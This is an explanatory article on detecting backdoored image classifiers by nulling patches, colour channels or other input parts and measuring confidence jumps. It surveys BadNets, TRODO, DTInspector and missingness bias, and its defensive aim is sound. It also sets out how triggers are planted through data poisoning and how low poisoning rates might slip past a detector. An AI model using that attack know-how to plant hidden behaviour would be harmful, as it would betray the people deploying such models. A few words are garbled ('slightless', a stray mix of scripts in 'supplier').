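# Testing an image classifier for backdoors by removing parts of its input and watching its confidence

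## Backdoored image classifiers and the idea of the test

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed-limit sign". A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that makes the classifier output a class chosen by an attacker whenever a certain pattern appears in the picture. The pattern is called the trigger, and the chosen class is called the target class. On pictures without the trigger, the model works as its buyer expects, so the buyer has little reason to suspect a backdoor.

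A tester can check a model for a backdoor without having the trigger or access to the model's internals. The tester blanks out one part of an ordinary image at a time, or a few parts together, and records how the model's confidence in each class changes. If confidence in some class rises in a way not seen in clean models, the tester flags the model.

### From pixels to confidences

For the network, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high consists of 3,072 of them, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds offsets and applies a simple non-linear function. At the end comes one raw score per class, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

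$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $K$ the number of classes, $z_k$ the logit for class $k$, and $p_k$ the model's confidence in class $k$. The model's answer is the class with the highest confidence. (A confidence of 90% need not mean that the model is right nine times out of ten. It is only what the formula gives.)

In a constructed example with three classes, a photograph of a stop sign produces logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning", which softmax turns into confidences of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If something in the picture pushes the speed-limit logit up to 7 and leaves the other two alone, confidence in "speed limit" rises to 95%. Confidence in "stop" drops to about 5%, although its logit has not changed, because confidences always add up to one. When confidence in one class falls, confidence in at least one other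 must therefore rise, which causes a problem for the test later on.

### How a backdoor gets in

Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. An attacker who can add images to that set may not need to touch anything else. They copy some of the images, stamp the trigger on the copies, change the labels to the target class and put the copies in with the rest. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, write the stamping as a formula, here with $t$ for the trigger's pixels:

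$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The altered copies may show anything, so the trigger is the only reliable clue to their label. Training therefore teaches the classifier to respond to the trigger as well as to ordinary features such as wheels, faces or letters.

An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few images. Li and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition in which five altered images in a training set of 600,000 were enough to make the model respond to one particular picture, and fifty were enough for a reusable pattern such as a pair of glasses.

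In a widely known example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. To the training data they added copies of stop-sign images with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The percentage of images containing the trigger, here the yellow square, that a model assigns to the attacker's target class is called the attack success rate. On clean images, the network's average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

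The case differs in two ways from what a tester would typically meet now. The network was a detector (a Faster R-CNN, which finds the signs in a street scene as well as naming them), not a plain classifier. The trigger was also easy to see, whereas later attackers have learned to make triggers that people cannot see. The way the backdoor worked inside the network is still relevant. In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image, while the rest of the layer responded as it did without the trigger.

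A backdoor is a fault that someone has deliberately put in a model. Newcomers often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to fool an honestly trained model.

### Why accuracy testing misses it

The usual way to check a new model is to measure its accuracy on labelled images that were not used in training. In the journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues assume a buyer who does this and accepts the model only if its accuracy reaches an agreed figure. The attacker can plan for this check, and the hidden behaviour does not appear during it because the buyer's images do not contain the trigger.

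In their experiment with handwritten digits, one of the triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. The researchers had checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary digit images, so no number of ordinary digits would have set off the backdoor. In the 2017 version of the work, the backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a backdoor, and for some choices of target it was slightly lower.

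The backdoors in the traffic-sign networks were slightless well hidden. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the network whose trigger was a yellow square, and to 76.3% in one whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. Someone who had the same network trained without a backdoor might have noticed the drop. A buyer has no such network for comparison, and 83% on one class out of three could just as well result from an unlucky training run or a shortage of good photographs.

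### A verdict on the model, not on the image

Defences against backdoors test either the model or a single image, and the two kinds are easy to confuse because they use similar techniques. Those that test single images do so while the model is in service. STRIP, by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), strongly perturbs each incoming image to find out whether it carries a trigger. The method in *TrojanDec* (2025) even uses masks, covering parts of one test image and comparing the features that the network computes before and after.

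A model-level test, by contrast, is used to decide whether the model itself has a backdoor, ideally before anyone deploys it. The tester has no image containing the trigger and may never see one. Covering a trigger should stop the backdoor from working and make confidence in the target class fall sharply. Clean images have no trigger to cover, so the tester looks instead for a rise in confidence, which has to come from some other weakness that the backdoor has left in the model.

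The tester's position is that of someone who has received a model from somebody else. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme run by the American intelligence agency IARPA, give the practical reason for working this way. Many organisations take their models from vendors or open repositories and have little or no view of the training data. So the tester is assumed to have:

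- the trained model, which they can run as often as they like;
- some clean images of the kind the model is for;
- the confidences for every class, and not only the winning answer.

The tester does not have the training data and does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether there is a backdoor at all. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) assumes a similar position for its search for triggers. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes detectors of this sort for often requiring knowledge of the attack, the logits, or the model's parameters. Blanking out parts of images requires neither the parameters nor knowledge of the attack, but the criticism still partly applies, because the test needs the model's confidence, which a service that returns only the name of the winning class does not provide.

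### The procedure

A component is any part of the input that the tester can remove separately, such as a pixel, a square patch, a colour channel or a frequency band. Nulling a component means replacing it with a fill value, which is meant to carry no information and might be black, the mean colour or a blur. Nulling a patch uses the same arithmetic as stamping a trigger, with the fill value in place of the trigger's pixels.

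1. Record the baseline. Run every clean image $x$ through the model and store the confidence $p_k(x)$ for each class $k$.
2. Null the components. For each image, replace component $j$ with the fill value, which gives an altered image $x^{(j)}$. Do this for every component in turn, and for small groups of components if time allows.
3. Record the confidence jumps. Run the altered images and compute $\Delta_{k,j}(x) = p_k(x^{(j)}) - p_k(x)$ for every class. A positive value is a jump, and a negative one means that confidence fell.
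4. Score each class. Combine all of a class's changes, over every image and every component, into a single number $s_k$.
5. Compare with a threshold. If the highest $s_k$ is above the threshold, flag the model and treat that class as the suspected target class.

The first three steps are routine, and most of the difficulty is in the last one. Blanking out the middle of a stop sign is likely to make any model, clean or not, less confident in "stop", and the lost confidence must go to some other class. Jumps are therefore normal. To judge how large or lopsided they must be to suggest a backdoor, the tester needs reference models that are known to be clean and are scored in exactly the same way. This requirement is quite demanding when clean models for the same task are hard to find.

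### A running example

The example that follows is constructed. It has no experiment behind it, and its only purpose is to give the steps some numbers.

A company has bought a classifier that takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and sorts them into ten classes, numbered 0 to 9. The tester has 100 clean images, ten from each class, and divides each one into an eight by eight grid. Each of the 64 patches is 4 by 4 pixels and covers about 1.6% of the image. Step 1 takes 100 runs of the model, and nulling every patch of every image takes another 6,400. These runs give 64,000 changes in confidence, 6,400 for each class. With a classifier this small, ordinary hardware would complete all the runs very quickly.

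Suppose one of the images belongs to class 3. At baseline, the model gives class 3 a confidence of 91% and class 7 only 2%. When the tester blanks out one patch near the middle, class 3 falls to 48% and class 7 rises to 45%, a confidence jump of 43 percentage points. This alone is not alarming, since class 7 may simply look like class 3 with the middle missing. It would be more suspicious if removing any patch also raised the confidence in class 7 for images from the other classes, and if the reference models didn't show this pattern.

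### Where the procedure stands in the literature

No paper appears to have published exactly this procedure under the names nulling, feature nullification, occlusion or masking. It may exist in a patent, or in work that uses another term such as "ablation". For now, the test is best treated as a combination of steps from several related published methods.

The most similar method is that of Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020). In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, they add random noise of increasing strength to whole images and measure the share of noisy images on which the model's top confidence exceeds a cut-off. As the noise grows, that share rises quickly towards 100% in their backdoored networks but slowly in their clean ones. The confident answers concentrate in the target class, which they call a "sink". The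 nulling test instead removes parts of the image, and it measures how far confidence has risen from a baseline rather than how often it is high.

*CBD* (2023) is a good precedent for the comparison with clean models. The defender adds noise many times to one clean image per class, measures how strongly the model's decisions concentrate in a single class, and compares the result with the same statistic from "shadow" models trained on clean data. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) also works class by class. The defender counts an object detector's confident predictions for each class and flags the model if the counts diverge too far. *One-Pixel Signature* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) is a precedent for altering the input one small piece at a time, since it changes single pixels in a blank or average image.

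The nulling test belongs to neither of the two main strategies that Reese and colleagues say emerged from the IARPA programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. Trigger inversion works backwards to reconstruct a pattern that sets off the backdoor. They judge inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, though it takes a lot of computation. The nulling test also seems to have no published detection rate, and the rates in papers on related tests are for different procedures.

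## Why removing part of an image can raise a backdoored model's confidence

Covering part of a picture removes information, so an ideal classifier becomes less confident in its answer on average, although its confidence can rise for a single picture. Working through the ideal case shows which rises in confidence need an explanation.

### What an ideal classifier would do

Call the part that the tester removes $h$ and the rest of the image $r$. An ideal classifier gives each class its true probability in view of what the image shows. With $h$ missing, it has to allow for everything that could have been there, and to weight each possibility by how likely it is next to $r$:

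$$p(y\mid r)=\sum_h p(h\mid r)\,p(y\mid r,h)$$

The confidence without the missing part is therefore the mean of the confidences with it.

From this it follows that the average top confidence cannot rise. Whatever the gap contains, confidence in a class $k$ cannot exceed the highest confidence among all the classes. Averaging over the possible contents keeps this true. Because it is true for every $k$, it is also true for the class that comes top once the part is gone:

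$$\max_k p(k\mid r)\;\le\;\sum_h p(h\mid r)\,\max_k p(k\mid r,h)$$

By Jensen's inequality, the top confidence after removal is at most the average top confidence before it, because the maximum is a convex function. The two are equal only if the same class comes top whatever the gap contains.

A constructed example with two classes shows that removing part of an image can still raise confidence on a single image. Suppose the hidden part has two equally likely values, and class 1 has a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.4 with the other. Once the part is removed, the two images look the same and class 1 gets 0.65 in both. The top confidences were 0.90 for class 1 and 0.60 for class 2, so their mean falls from 0.75 to 0.65, as it must. But the second image's top confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.65, and its answer changes from class 2 to class 1. A tester who looked only at that image would record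 a confidence jump of 25 percentage points in class 1, even though nothing is wrong with the classifier.

In the other image, class 1 loses exactly 25 points. This follows from the first equation, which implies that removing a part doesn't change an ideal classifier's confidence in any given class when averaged over all images. This result is more useful for the nulling test than the one about top confidence, because the test scores each class separately. Confidence in a class can be expected to jump on single images, but a class that gains confidence on average over many images departs from the ideal.

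Real classifiers, including clean ones, also depart from the ideal case. The argument assumes that the classifier averages over what might be in the gap, but a network does not do this. It processes a black square like any other pixels, and an unrealistic fill value can shift any model's confidences. The tester's images may also be unrepresentative of the model's training images. So the ideal case cannot replace the reference models.

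### Three routes to a jump

Removing part of an image could raise a backdoored model's confidence in the target class in three ways. The fill value may resemble the trigger, so the tester sets off the backdoor by accident. The removed part may have contained evidence for competing classes. Or the image may already carry the trigger, in which case removing the rest of the image raises confidence in the target class, and removing the trigger makes it collapse. The published evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others, and none of it comes from removing parts of clean images in the way the test requires.

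### A fill value that resembles the trigger

The effect is easiest to follow in the logits. This constructed example has three classes: the true class, the attacker's target and a third that is not involved.

| Situation | Logits (true, target, third) | Confidence in true class | Confidence in target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 4, 2.5, 0 | 81% | 18% |
| Patch nulled, clean model | 3, 2.5, 0 | 60% | 37% |
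| Patch nulled with a trigger-like fill, backdoored model | 3, 8.5, 0 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

In the clean model, nulling the patch lowers the true class's logit by one point and leaves the other logits unchanged. In the backdoored model, nulling the same patch also raises the target class's logit by six points, because the fill looks enough like the trigger to activate the neurons that respond to it. The jump in confidence is 82 percentage points, compared with 19 in the clean model.

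The fill would not have to resemble the trigger closely. If it produced only a third of that response, raising the target's logit by two points to 4.5, confidence in the target class would still reach 81%. Softmax is exponential in the logits, so a fairly weak response is enough to change the answer when the competing classes are only a few points ahead.

An ordinary fill may or may not resemble an attacker's trigger. In one demonstration, Erichson and colleagues used a trigger of three by three pixels in the lower right corner of the image, each with the value 1, which would be white on a scale from 0 to 1. In the running example, the last of the tester's 64 patches covers the same corner. Filling that patch with white would reproduce all nine pixels of such a trigger but also whiten seven pixels that aren't part of it, while filling it with black would reproduce none of the trigger's pixels.

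A black fill could even work in the wrong direction. For a small change to the image, the change in a logit is roughly

$$\Delta z_k \approx \sum_i g_i^{(k)}\,(f_i - x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the original value of pixel $i$, $f_i$ the fill value, and $g_i^{(k)}$ the gradient, meaning how steeply the logit of class $k$ rises with that pixel. Erichson and colleagues computed gradients of this kind on noisy images and found unusually large ones at the trigger's pixels. If brightening those pixels raises the target's logit, then darkening them should lower it. Replacing a whole patch is not a small change, so the formula is a guide to the direction and little more, but it does suggest that a tester who tries a single fill colour could easily miss a trigger of the opposite colour.

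There is better evidence for what happens after a match. A backdoor might respond to its trigger only in images like those it was trained on, and a photograph with a flat square in it is not quite like them. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2024) tested models on images much further from the training data, known as out-of-distribution images. The researchers measured how far a model treats an image as ordinary by its top confidence, which is normally low for out-of-distribution images. They then laid the triggers of eight different attacks over such images, some of them plain random noise. The backdoored models' top confidence rose markedly compared with a clean classifier's, whatever the trigger looked like.

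Mirzaei and colleagues explain this by overfitting. The network has fitted the triggered training images so closely that its decision boundary is distorted, which leaves what they call blind spots, where the model is confident about images that look nothing like its clean training data. This supports the second half of the trigger-like-fill route, that something that works as a trigger can produce high confidence even where there is no recognisable object. The first half, that a black, grey or blurred patch will work as a trigger, remains conjecture.

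A scanner does not have the trigger, so the researchers look for the blind spots by search. Their method, TRODO, works as follows:

1. Make out-of-distribution images. If the defender has some clean images, rotate them, warp them and paste pieces of them in the wrong place until they no longer show a proper example of their class. If not, distort images from an unrelated collection.
2. Use the model's gradients to change each image in ten small steps, each one chosen to raise the top confidence, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.
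3. Average the rise in top confidence over all the images, and flag the model if the average is above a threshold derived from a clean classifier.

The score in the last step is close to a confidence jump, but it tracks the top confidence instead of the confidence in each class. The researchers tested the method on five sets of 320 models, one for each of five image collections. Half the models in each set were clean and half were backdoored, with 20 models for each of the eight attacks. When the attack sent every triggered image to one target class, TRODO judged 90.7% of the models correctly with a few clean images to work from and 79.4% with none. The results were lower on the models from the IARPA programme's competition, between 77% and 86% in the first five rounds and 61.3% in round 11, where guessing would have given about 50%.

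None of these percentages applies to nulling. TRODO searches for the direction in which the model's confidence rises fastest, which requires access to the model's internals. A nulling tester only inserts a fixed fill and records the resulting confidence. A search may therefore find a small blind spot that a grey square would miss.

One of their comparisons is more encouraging. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, TRODO was 96.8% accurate when it started from STL-10, a collection of similar photographs, but 78.7% accurate when it started from Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothes. For models trained on handwritten digits, it was more accurate with the clothes (94.6%) than with the photographs (70.9%). The method apparently works best with images that are only slightly out of distribution, as a photograph with one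 patch missing would be. The researchers attribute this to such images lying closer to the decision boundary. However, they also used each collection to set the search limit and the threshold, so the starting images alone may not explain the differences in accuracy.

For a linear model and a simplified two-layer network, the TRODO paper proves that sensitivity to small changes in the input grows at least in proportion to the ratio of triggered to clean training images multiplied by the size of the trigger. In the linear case, this is because the model can respond to the trigger only through larger weights, which also amplify other changes. The theory is suggestive at best for deep networks. In the paper's own experiments, TRODO's detection accuracy rose only from 88.8% to 90.7% when the share of training images carrying the trigger rose from 1% to 10%.

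### Evidence that competes with the target class

The clean model in the table above shows that confidence in a class can rise just because a competing class's logit falls. The target's logit stayed at 2.5, but its confidence rose from 18% to 37% because the true class's logit fell by one point. If the tester nulls a more important patch and the true class's logit drops to 1, confidence in the target class reaches 77%, even though the target's logit is still 2.5.

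Removing part of an image can also raise a clean model's confidence in a class, usually the one that was in second place. The nulling test would reveal a backdoor only if the target class were in second place unusually often, for pictures of all kinds, and the reasons to expect this are weaker than one would like.

Removing part of an image can raise a backdoored model's confidence in the target class for one reason that follows from the ideal-classifier argument: the removed part may have shown that the trigger was absent. This assumes the classifier is ideal for the attacker's training data. Suppose 10% of the training images that show a dog have the trigger in the bottom right corner, and the attacker has given all of those the target label. When the classifier sees a dog and an ordinary corner, it gives the target class almost no confidence, because the trigger isn't there. If the tester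 hides the corner, the trigger could be there, so the correct confidence in the target class rises to 10%.

The rule that average confidence stays the same still holds over the attacker's full set of dogs. Confidence rises from 0% to 10% on nine images in ten and falls from 100% to 10% on the other one, so the changes cancel out. But the tester has only clean images, so they see only the rises.

The effect is no larger than the share of triggered images. For the face-recognition attack that Li and colleagues describe, with fifty altered pictures among 600,000, it would be about a hundredth of a percentage point, too small for a tester to find among the ordinary jumps in confidence. A real network also has never learned that a grey square means "unknown", so there is no particular reason to expect it to follow this arithmetic.

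The observational evidence is somewhat better. Erichson and colleagues found that confident answers drift towards the target class, the "sink", as noise drowns out the image. We would expect this if a backdoored network picks the target class whenever it lacks other evidence. To examine this drift, they trained a network on a small four-class example, with the trigger in 10% of the training images. They added increasing noise to images from the three non-target classes and tracked the logits, averaged over 200 random runs. The noise had little effect on the clean network's logits, but it moved the backdoored network's logits steadily towards the target class.

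They also calculated that very weak noise should, on average, leave every logit unchanged, because the upward and downward pushes cancel. The sink is therefore a nonlinear effect that appears only when the disturbance is fairly strong. Nulling one patch leaves most of the image untouched, so the tester may have to null several together to produce a similar effect, and it may not occur with patches at all.

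Noise is also an ambiguous probe. It destroys the evidence for the true class, but it scatters bright and dark pixels over the image as well, and some of these may partly match the trigger. The experiment cannot separate lost competition from accidental triggering. With nulled images a tester has some chance of telling them apart, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two confidences. In the constructed example, the target class is 2.5 points ahead of the third class in the original image and in the clean model's nulled one. With the trigger-like fill it is 8.5 points ahead. A target class that gains on every other class is rising on its own account, whereas one that gains only on the true class has probably just inherited its confidence. (This assumes that nulling leaves the third class alone, which in practice it often won't.)

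The noise experiments make it plausible that lost evidence also benefits the target class more than other classes in nulled images, but this is still a conjecture until someone runs the experiment with patches.

### An image that already carries the trigger

When the image given to the same backdoored model has the real trigger in one corner, the logits are 4 for the true class, 8.5 for the target and 0 for the third, and confidence in the target class is 98.9%. Nulling part of the object lowers the true class's logit by 1 and raises confidence in the target to 99.6%, a gain of less than one percentage point because confidence was already close to 100%. Nulling the trigger instead returns the target's logit to 2.5 and lowers confidence in it to 18%. With a strong trigger, the fall is therefore far easier to see than the rise. With a weak trigger that adds only 2 to the target's logit, the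 rise is larger, and confidence in the target class goes from 62% to 81% when part of the object is nulled.

This is the best supported of the three routes. The evidence comes from *Confidence Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a detector called DTInspector. (This is a different team from the one behind *Neural Cleanse*, despite the same first two surnames.) The detector is based on the observation that, for a small number of altered images to create a reliable backdoor, the model has to learn them very thoroughly, and so becomes more confident about them than about clean images. On CIFAR-10, with a small square as the trigger, average confidence was 0.95 on the triggered training images and 0.92 on the clean images of the target class by the time the attack success rate had reached 85%. The other attacks they tried showed the same pattern.

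There is also a supporting theorem, but it is weaker evidence than the measurements. Its derivation treats the trigger as a change small enough to leave out of the formulas, but a network that did not respond to the trigger would have no backdoor.

A difference of 0.03 is too small to use directly, as the researchers' own comparison shows. They took confident and unconfident training images from each class and compared the network's internal features for the two groups. This wrongly flagged the clean CIFAR-10 model and a clean traffic-sign model, and it missed one backdoored model altogether. DTInspector makes the difference larger by covering things up. For each class in turn, the defender

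1. sorts the training images that the model assigns to the class by confidence, and takes the 50 highest and the 50 lowest;
2. learns a small patch, both its position and its pixels, that moves nearly all of the 50 confident images out of the class;
3. puts the same patch on the 50 unconfident images and counts how many of them change class too.

In a clean class, the patch has to disrupt images of that class in general, so it works on both confident and unconfident images. In the target class, most confident images contain the trigger, and the easiest way to change their label is to spoil it. The patch then has little effect on the unconfident images, which have no trigger. A class with an unusually low count in the last step is the suspected target.

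The learned patches did land on the triggers, and disrupting a trigger's key pixels, without covering it completely, was enough to return the images to their original classes. Trained networks therefore showed the same collapse as the constructed example. The later conference version, *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* by Wang, Yao and colleagues, reports that the detector gave the right verdict and target class in 20 of 21 combinations of attack and image collection. The exception was a set of face photographs in which the trigger, an artificial reflection, lay over the middle of the face. A patch there changes the prediction whether or not a trigger is present.

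The detector flags a model when its anomaly index, which measures how far the oddest class lies from the rest, is above 3.5. Wang and colleagues obtained an index of about 200 for the square trigger on CIFAR-10 but only 3.66 and 3.7 for two of the attacks on traffic signs, so their count of 16 out of 17 in the first version includes some narrow passes. They also gradually lowered the share of altered training images. The detector still worked at 0.07%, where the attack success rate was 72%, but failed at 0.06%, where it was 66%. An attacker who accepts a success rate of about two in three might therefore escape detection.

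DTInspector needs the training data, including the triggered images, so a tester who nulls parts of clean images cannot copy it. Defenders who mask suspicious images at run time can more easily use the collapse in confidence that occurs when a trigger is masked. The nulling tester might still see this collapse if the supријplier of the model also supplied the "clean" images, since a few of them could contain the trigger. In that case, a sudden fall in confidence for one class when a particular patch is removed would be worth following up.

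The confidence figures are somewhat relevant to clean images because the fill can resemble the trigger. A model that gives its triggered training images an average confidence of 0.95 has learned a strong response to the trigger, so a fill that fully activated this response should bring the target class close to certainty. Class 7 reached only 45% in the running example, well below that level.

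## Making the altered images: what to remove, what to put in its place, and how many parts at once

Nulling part of an image removes its content and replaces it with a fill, and either change might affect a backdoor. The fill may happen to resemble the trigger, or the removed content may have been evidence against the target class. The tester wants altered images that give both effects a reasonable chance of showing up, without running the model millions of times.

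### Which parts to remove

Clean images have no trigger to cover, so a component's shape matters mostly because the fill takes that shape. A blanked pixel is a dot, and a blanked patch is a square that looks much like a sticker. The table pairs each kind of component with the triggers that its removal could imitate. The pairings are based on how the altered images look, and nobody appears to have measured them.

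| Component | Effect of nulling it | Trigger it might imitate | Number per image in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | A dot | A single odd pixel | 1,024 |
| Square patch | A flat square | A sticker or stamped square | 64 |
| Segmented region | A flat, irregular shape | A polygon | Depends on the segmentation |
| Colour channel | A colour cast over the whole picture | A photo filter or tint | 3 |
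| Frequency band | Detail of one scale disappears everywhere | Blurring, or faint stripes | As many as the tester defines |
| Principal component | One broad pattern of light and dark disappears | A faint overlay | At most 99 |

Removing only squares may not be enough. The IARPA programme models used in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) had two kinds of trigger: polygons of random shape, size and colour, and Instagram-style photo filters. A segmentation algorithm such as SLIC, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, produces irregular regions that are closer to polygons. However, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) notes that the outline of a blanked region can itself reveal what was there, so a dog-shaped hole may still give the model evidence of a dog.

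A filter changes every pixel, so a patch can't imitate it. Blanking a color channel works as a crude filter. Blanking green, for example, tints the whole picture magenta. Testing all three channels takes only three runs per image.

Deleting high frequencies from clean images is unlikely to expose a backdoor. Many triggers have sharp edges, and removing fine detail makes an image look less like one with such a trigger. In the report by Reese and colleagues, a team from Boston University describes blurring incoming images, or deleting their high frequencies with a Fourier transform, to disable any trigger they might carry, but clean images have no trigger to disable. Removing a narrow frequency band is slightly more promising. Subtracting a wave from an image is the same as adding that wave upside down, so the result could by luck resemble a trigger made of faint stripes.

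Principal components are the directions in which the clean images vary most. Nulling the component with direction $v$ (a vector of length one) means setting an image's position along it to the average:

$$x' = x - \big(v\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,v$$

Here $\mu$ is the average clean image. If clean images hardly vary along $v$, the term in brackets is close to zero and nulling $v$ barely changes the picture. Attackers tend to choose patterns that are rare in ordinary pictures, so nulling is likely to have the least effect along the directions that matter most. The tester's 100 images also define at most 99 directions $v$ in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

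More than one representation may still be worth trying. UNICORN, a trigger-inversion method that Reese and colleagues describe, treats every trigger as a replacement of some elements of the input, such as pixels, frequencies or something more abstract. Across eight attack methods, the triggers it reconstructed had an average attack success rate of 95.6%. But UNICORN searches for a replacement that works, while a nulling tester inserts a fixed one without knowing whether it will work. Patches are the natural place to start, with colour channels added because they take little extra work.

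### What to put in the gap

Black is the most common fill, and also the easiest to get wrong. Most image pipelines normalise each colour channel before the network sees it, by subtracting the channel's average $\mu$ over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A normalised value of zero therefore means $x=\mu$, the mean colour. With the averages commonly used for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this is a slightly warm grey. Black is about −2.1, −2.0 and −1.8 in the red, green and blue channels. A tester who writes zeros into the normalised image and calls the fill "black" has tested grey. If the suspect model and the reference models normalise differently, the same zeros represent different colours in each, so it is safer to fill the raw image and then apply each model's own preprocessing.

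A fill has no effect if it matches the pixels it replaces. Gu and colleagues put their single-pixel trigger in a corner of the digit images that is always dark, so filling that pixel with black or with its mean colour across the images changes nothing, and only a bright fill can set off the backdoor.

Blurring a patch removes less information than filling it with a flat colour. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tried a strong Gaussian blur as a fill and could still roughly recognise completely blurred pictures. A blurred patch therefore keeps some of the evidence for the true class, and its soft edges make it a poor imitation of a sticker.

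An advantage of noise is that repeated draws try many different patterns in the same place. A 4-by-4-pixel colour patch has 48 values, so a draw is extremely unlikely to match a patterned trigger exactly, but a partial match may be enough to raise confidence.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. It takes a lot of computation, and Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that it can restore what the tester meant to remove. If a dog's snout is missing, for example, the model may paint in another snout. But plausible content is also the fill least likely to resemble an artificial trigger, so inpainting could serve as a control. If confidence still jumps when natural-looking background replaces the grey square, the square's colour was probably not the cause.

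### Missingness bias

A photograph with a black square in it is unfamiliar to a network, which may react to the square itself. Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They removed 16 by 16 pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet pictures and compared two kinds of network. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so needs a value at every position. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and turns each one into a token. The researchers blacked out the patches for the ResNet and left out the corresponding tokens for the transformer.

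As the researchers removed patches, the ResNet increasingly chose a few unrelated classes, especially "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its answers changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image gone, they were mostly unrelated to what remained. The transformer mostly kept its original answer or chose a related class.

The nulling test could mistake a clean ResNet for a backdoored one if the ResNet calls half-covered pictures of all kinds "crossword puzzle", because the tester expects a backdoored model to gain confidence in a single class whatever the picture shows. Changing the fill does not remove the problem. Jain and colleagues got much the same result with the mean colour, with one random colour per picture and with a random colour for each pixel, while blur reduced the bias but did not end it. The effect did not depend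 on the patch size, except that it was weaker with very large patches. It also appeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are the size of those in the running example. The researchers enlarged these pictures to 224 pixels, so each patch covered little more than two original pixels in each direction.

The amount and arrangement of the covering affect accuracy, as does its colour. Balasubramanian and Feizi found grey less harmful than black for a ResNet-50. They also found that covering random patches hurt accuracy faster than covering the most important ones first. Their explanation is that the important patches tend to lie together and leave one solid hole, whereas scattered black squares look like a maze. Nulling one patch out of 64 should do far less harm than the heavy masking in these experiments, but the harm grows when the tester nulls several patches at once, especially if they are scattered.

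Vision transformers are less prone to missingness bias, but how the tester removes the patch matters. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that tokens can be discarded without causing any such bias. Jain and colleagues' measurements support a slightly weaker claim. Blacking out pixels disturbed their transformer much less than the ResNet, and dropping tokens disturbed it less still. Blacking out patches can still bias a transformer, however. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned one to find tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant areas, its answers shifted towards "healthy" although the tumour was still visible.

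Dropping tokens requires changing how the model runs, which takes more access than the nulling test assumes. A tester with that access could check whether a rise in confidence comes from the fill or from the loss of the patch. A dropped token leaves no fill that could resemble a trigger, so if class 7 gains confidence when a patch is white but not when its token is missing, the white square is the likelier cause. Balasubramanian and Feizi's own method, layer masking, would allow a similar comparison in convolutional networks. At each layer, it fills the edge of the gap with averages of neighbouring values and passes the mask to the next layer. A ResNet-50 using this method kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of each image removed.

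Other remedies are better suited to explaining a model than to testing it for a backdoor. Retraining the ResNet with half the patches blacked out greatly reduced the bias in Jain and colleagues' experiments, but retraining changes the model and may remove the backdoor. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its logits $z$ with a fitted linear formula, $Wz+b$, which for ten classes has only 110 adjustable numbers. They report that it often matches or beats remedies that need more computation. Fitting such a correction to the suspect model would be a mistake in this test. The fitting pushes the answer on each altered image back towards the answer on the clean one, so it would also remove the drift towards the target class that the tester wants to measure.

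Their measure of the bias is more useful. It compares the share of altered images that the model assigns to each class, $a_k$, with the share of clean images, $c_k$:

$$B=\sum_{k} a_k \ln\frac{a_k}{c_k}$$

In a constructed example, a model assigns 10% of clean images to each of ten classes. After nulling, it assigns 28% to class 7 and 8% to each of the others, which gives $B\approx 0.13$, compared with zero if there were no drift. $B$ does not distinguish a target class from a "crossword puzzle", but computing it for the reference models shows how much drift a fill causes in clean networks. A fill with a very high $B$ there is a poor choice, because a backdoor's effect would have to be detected on top of that drift.

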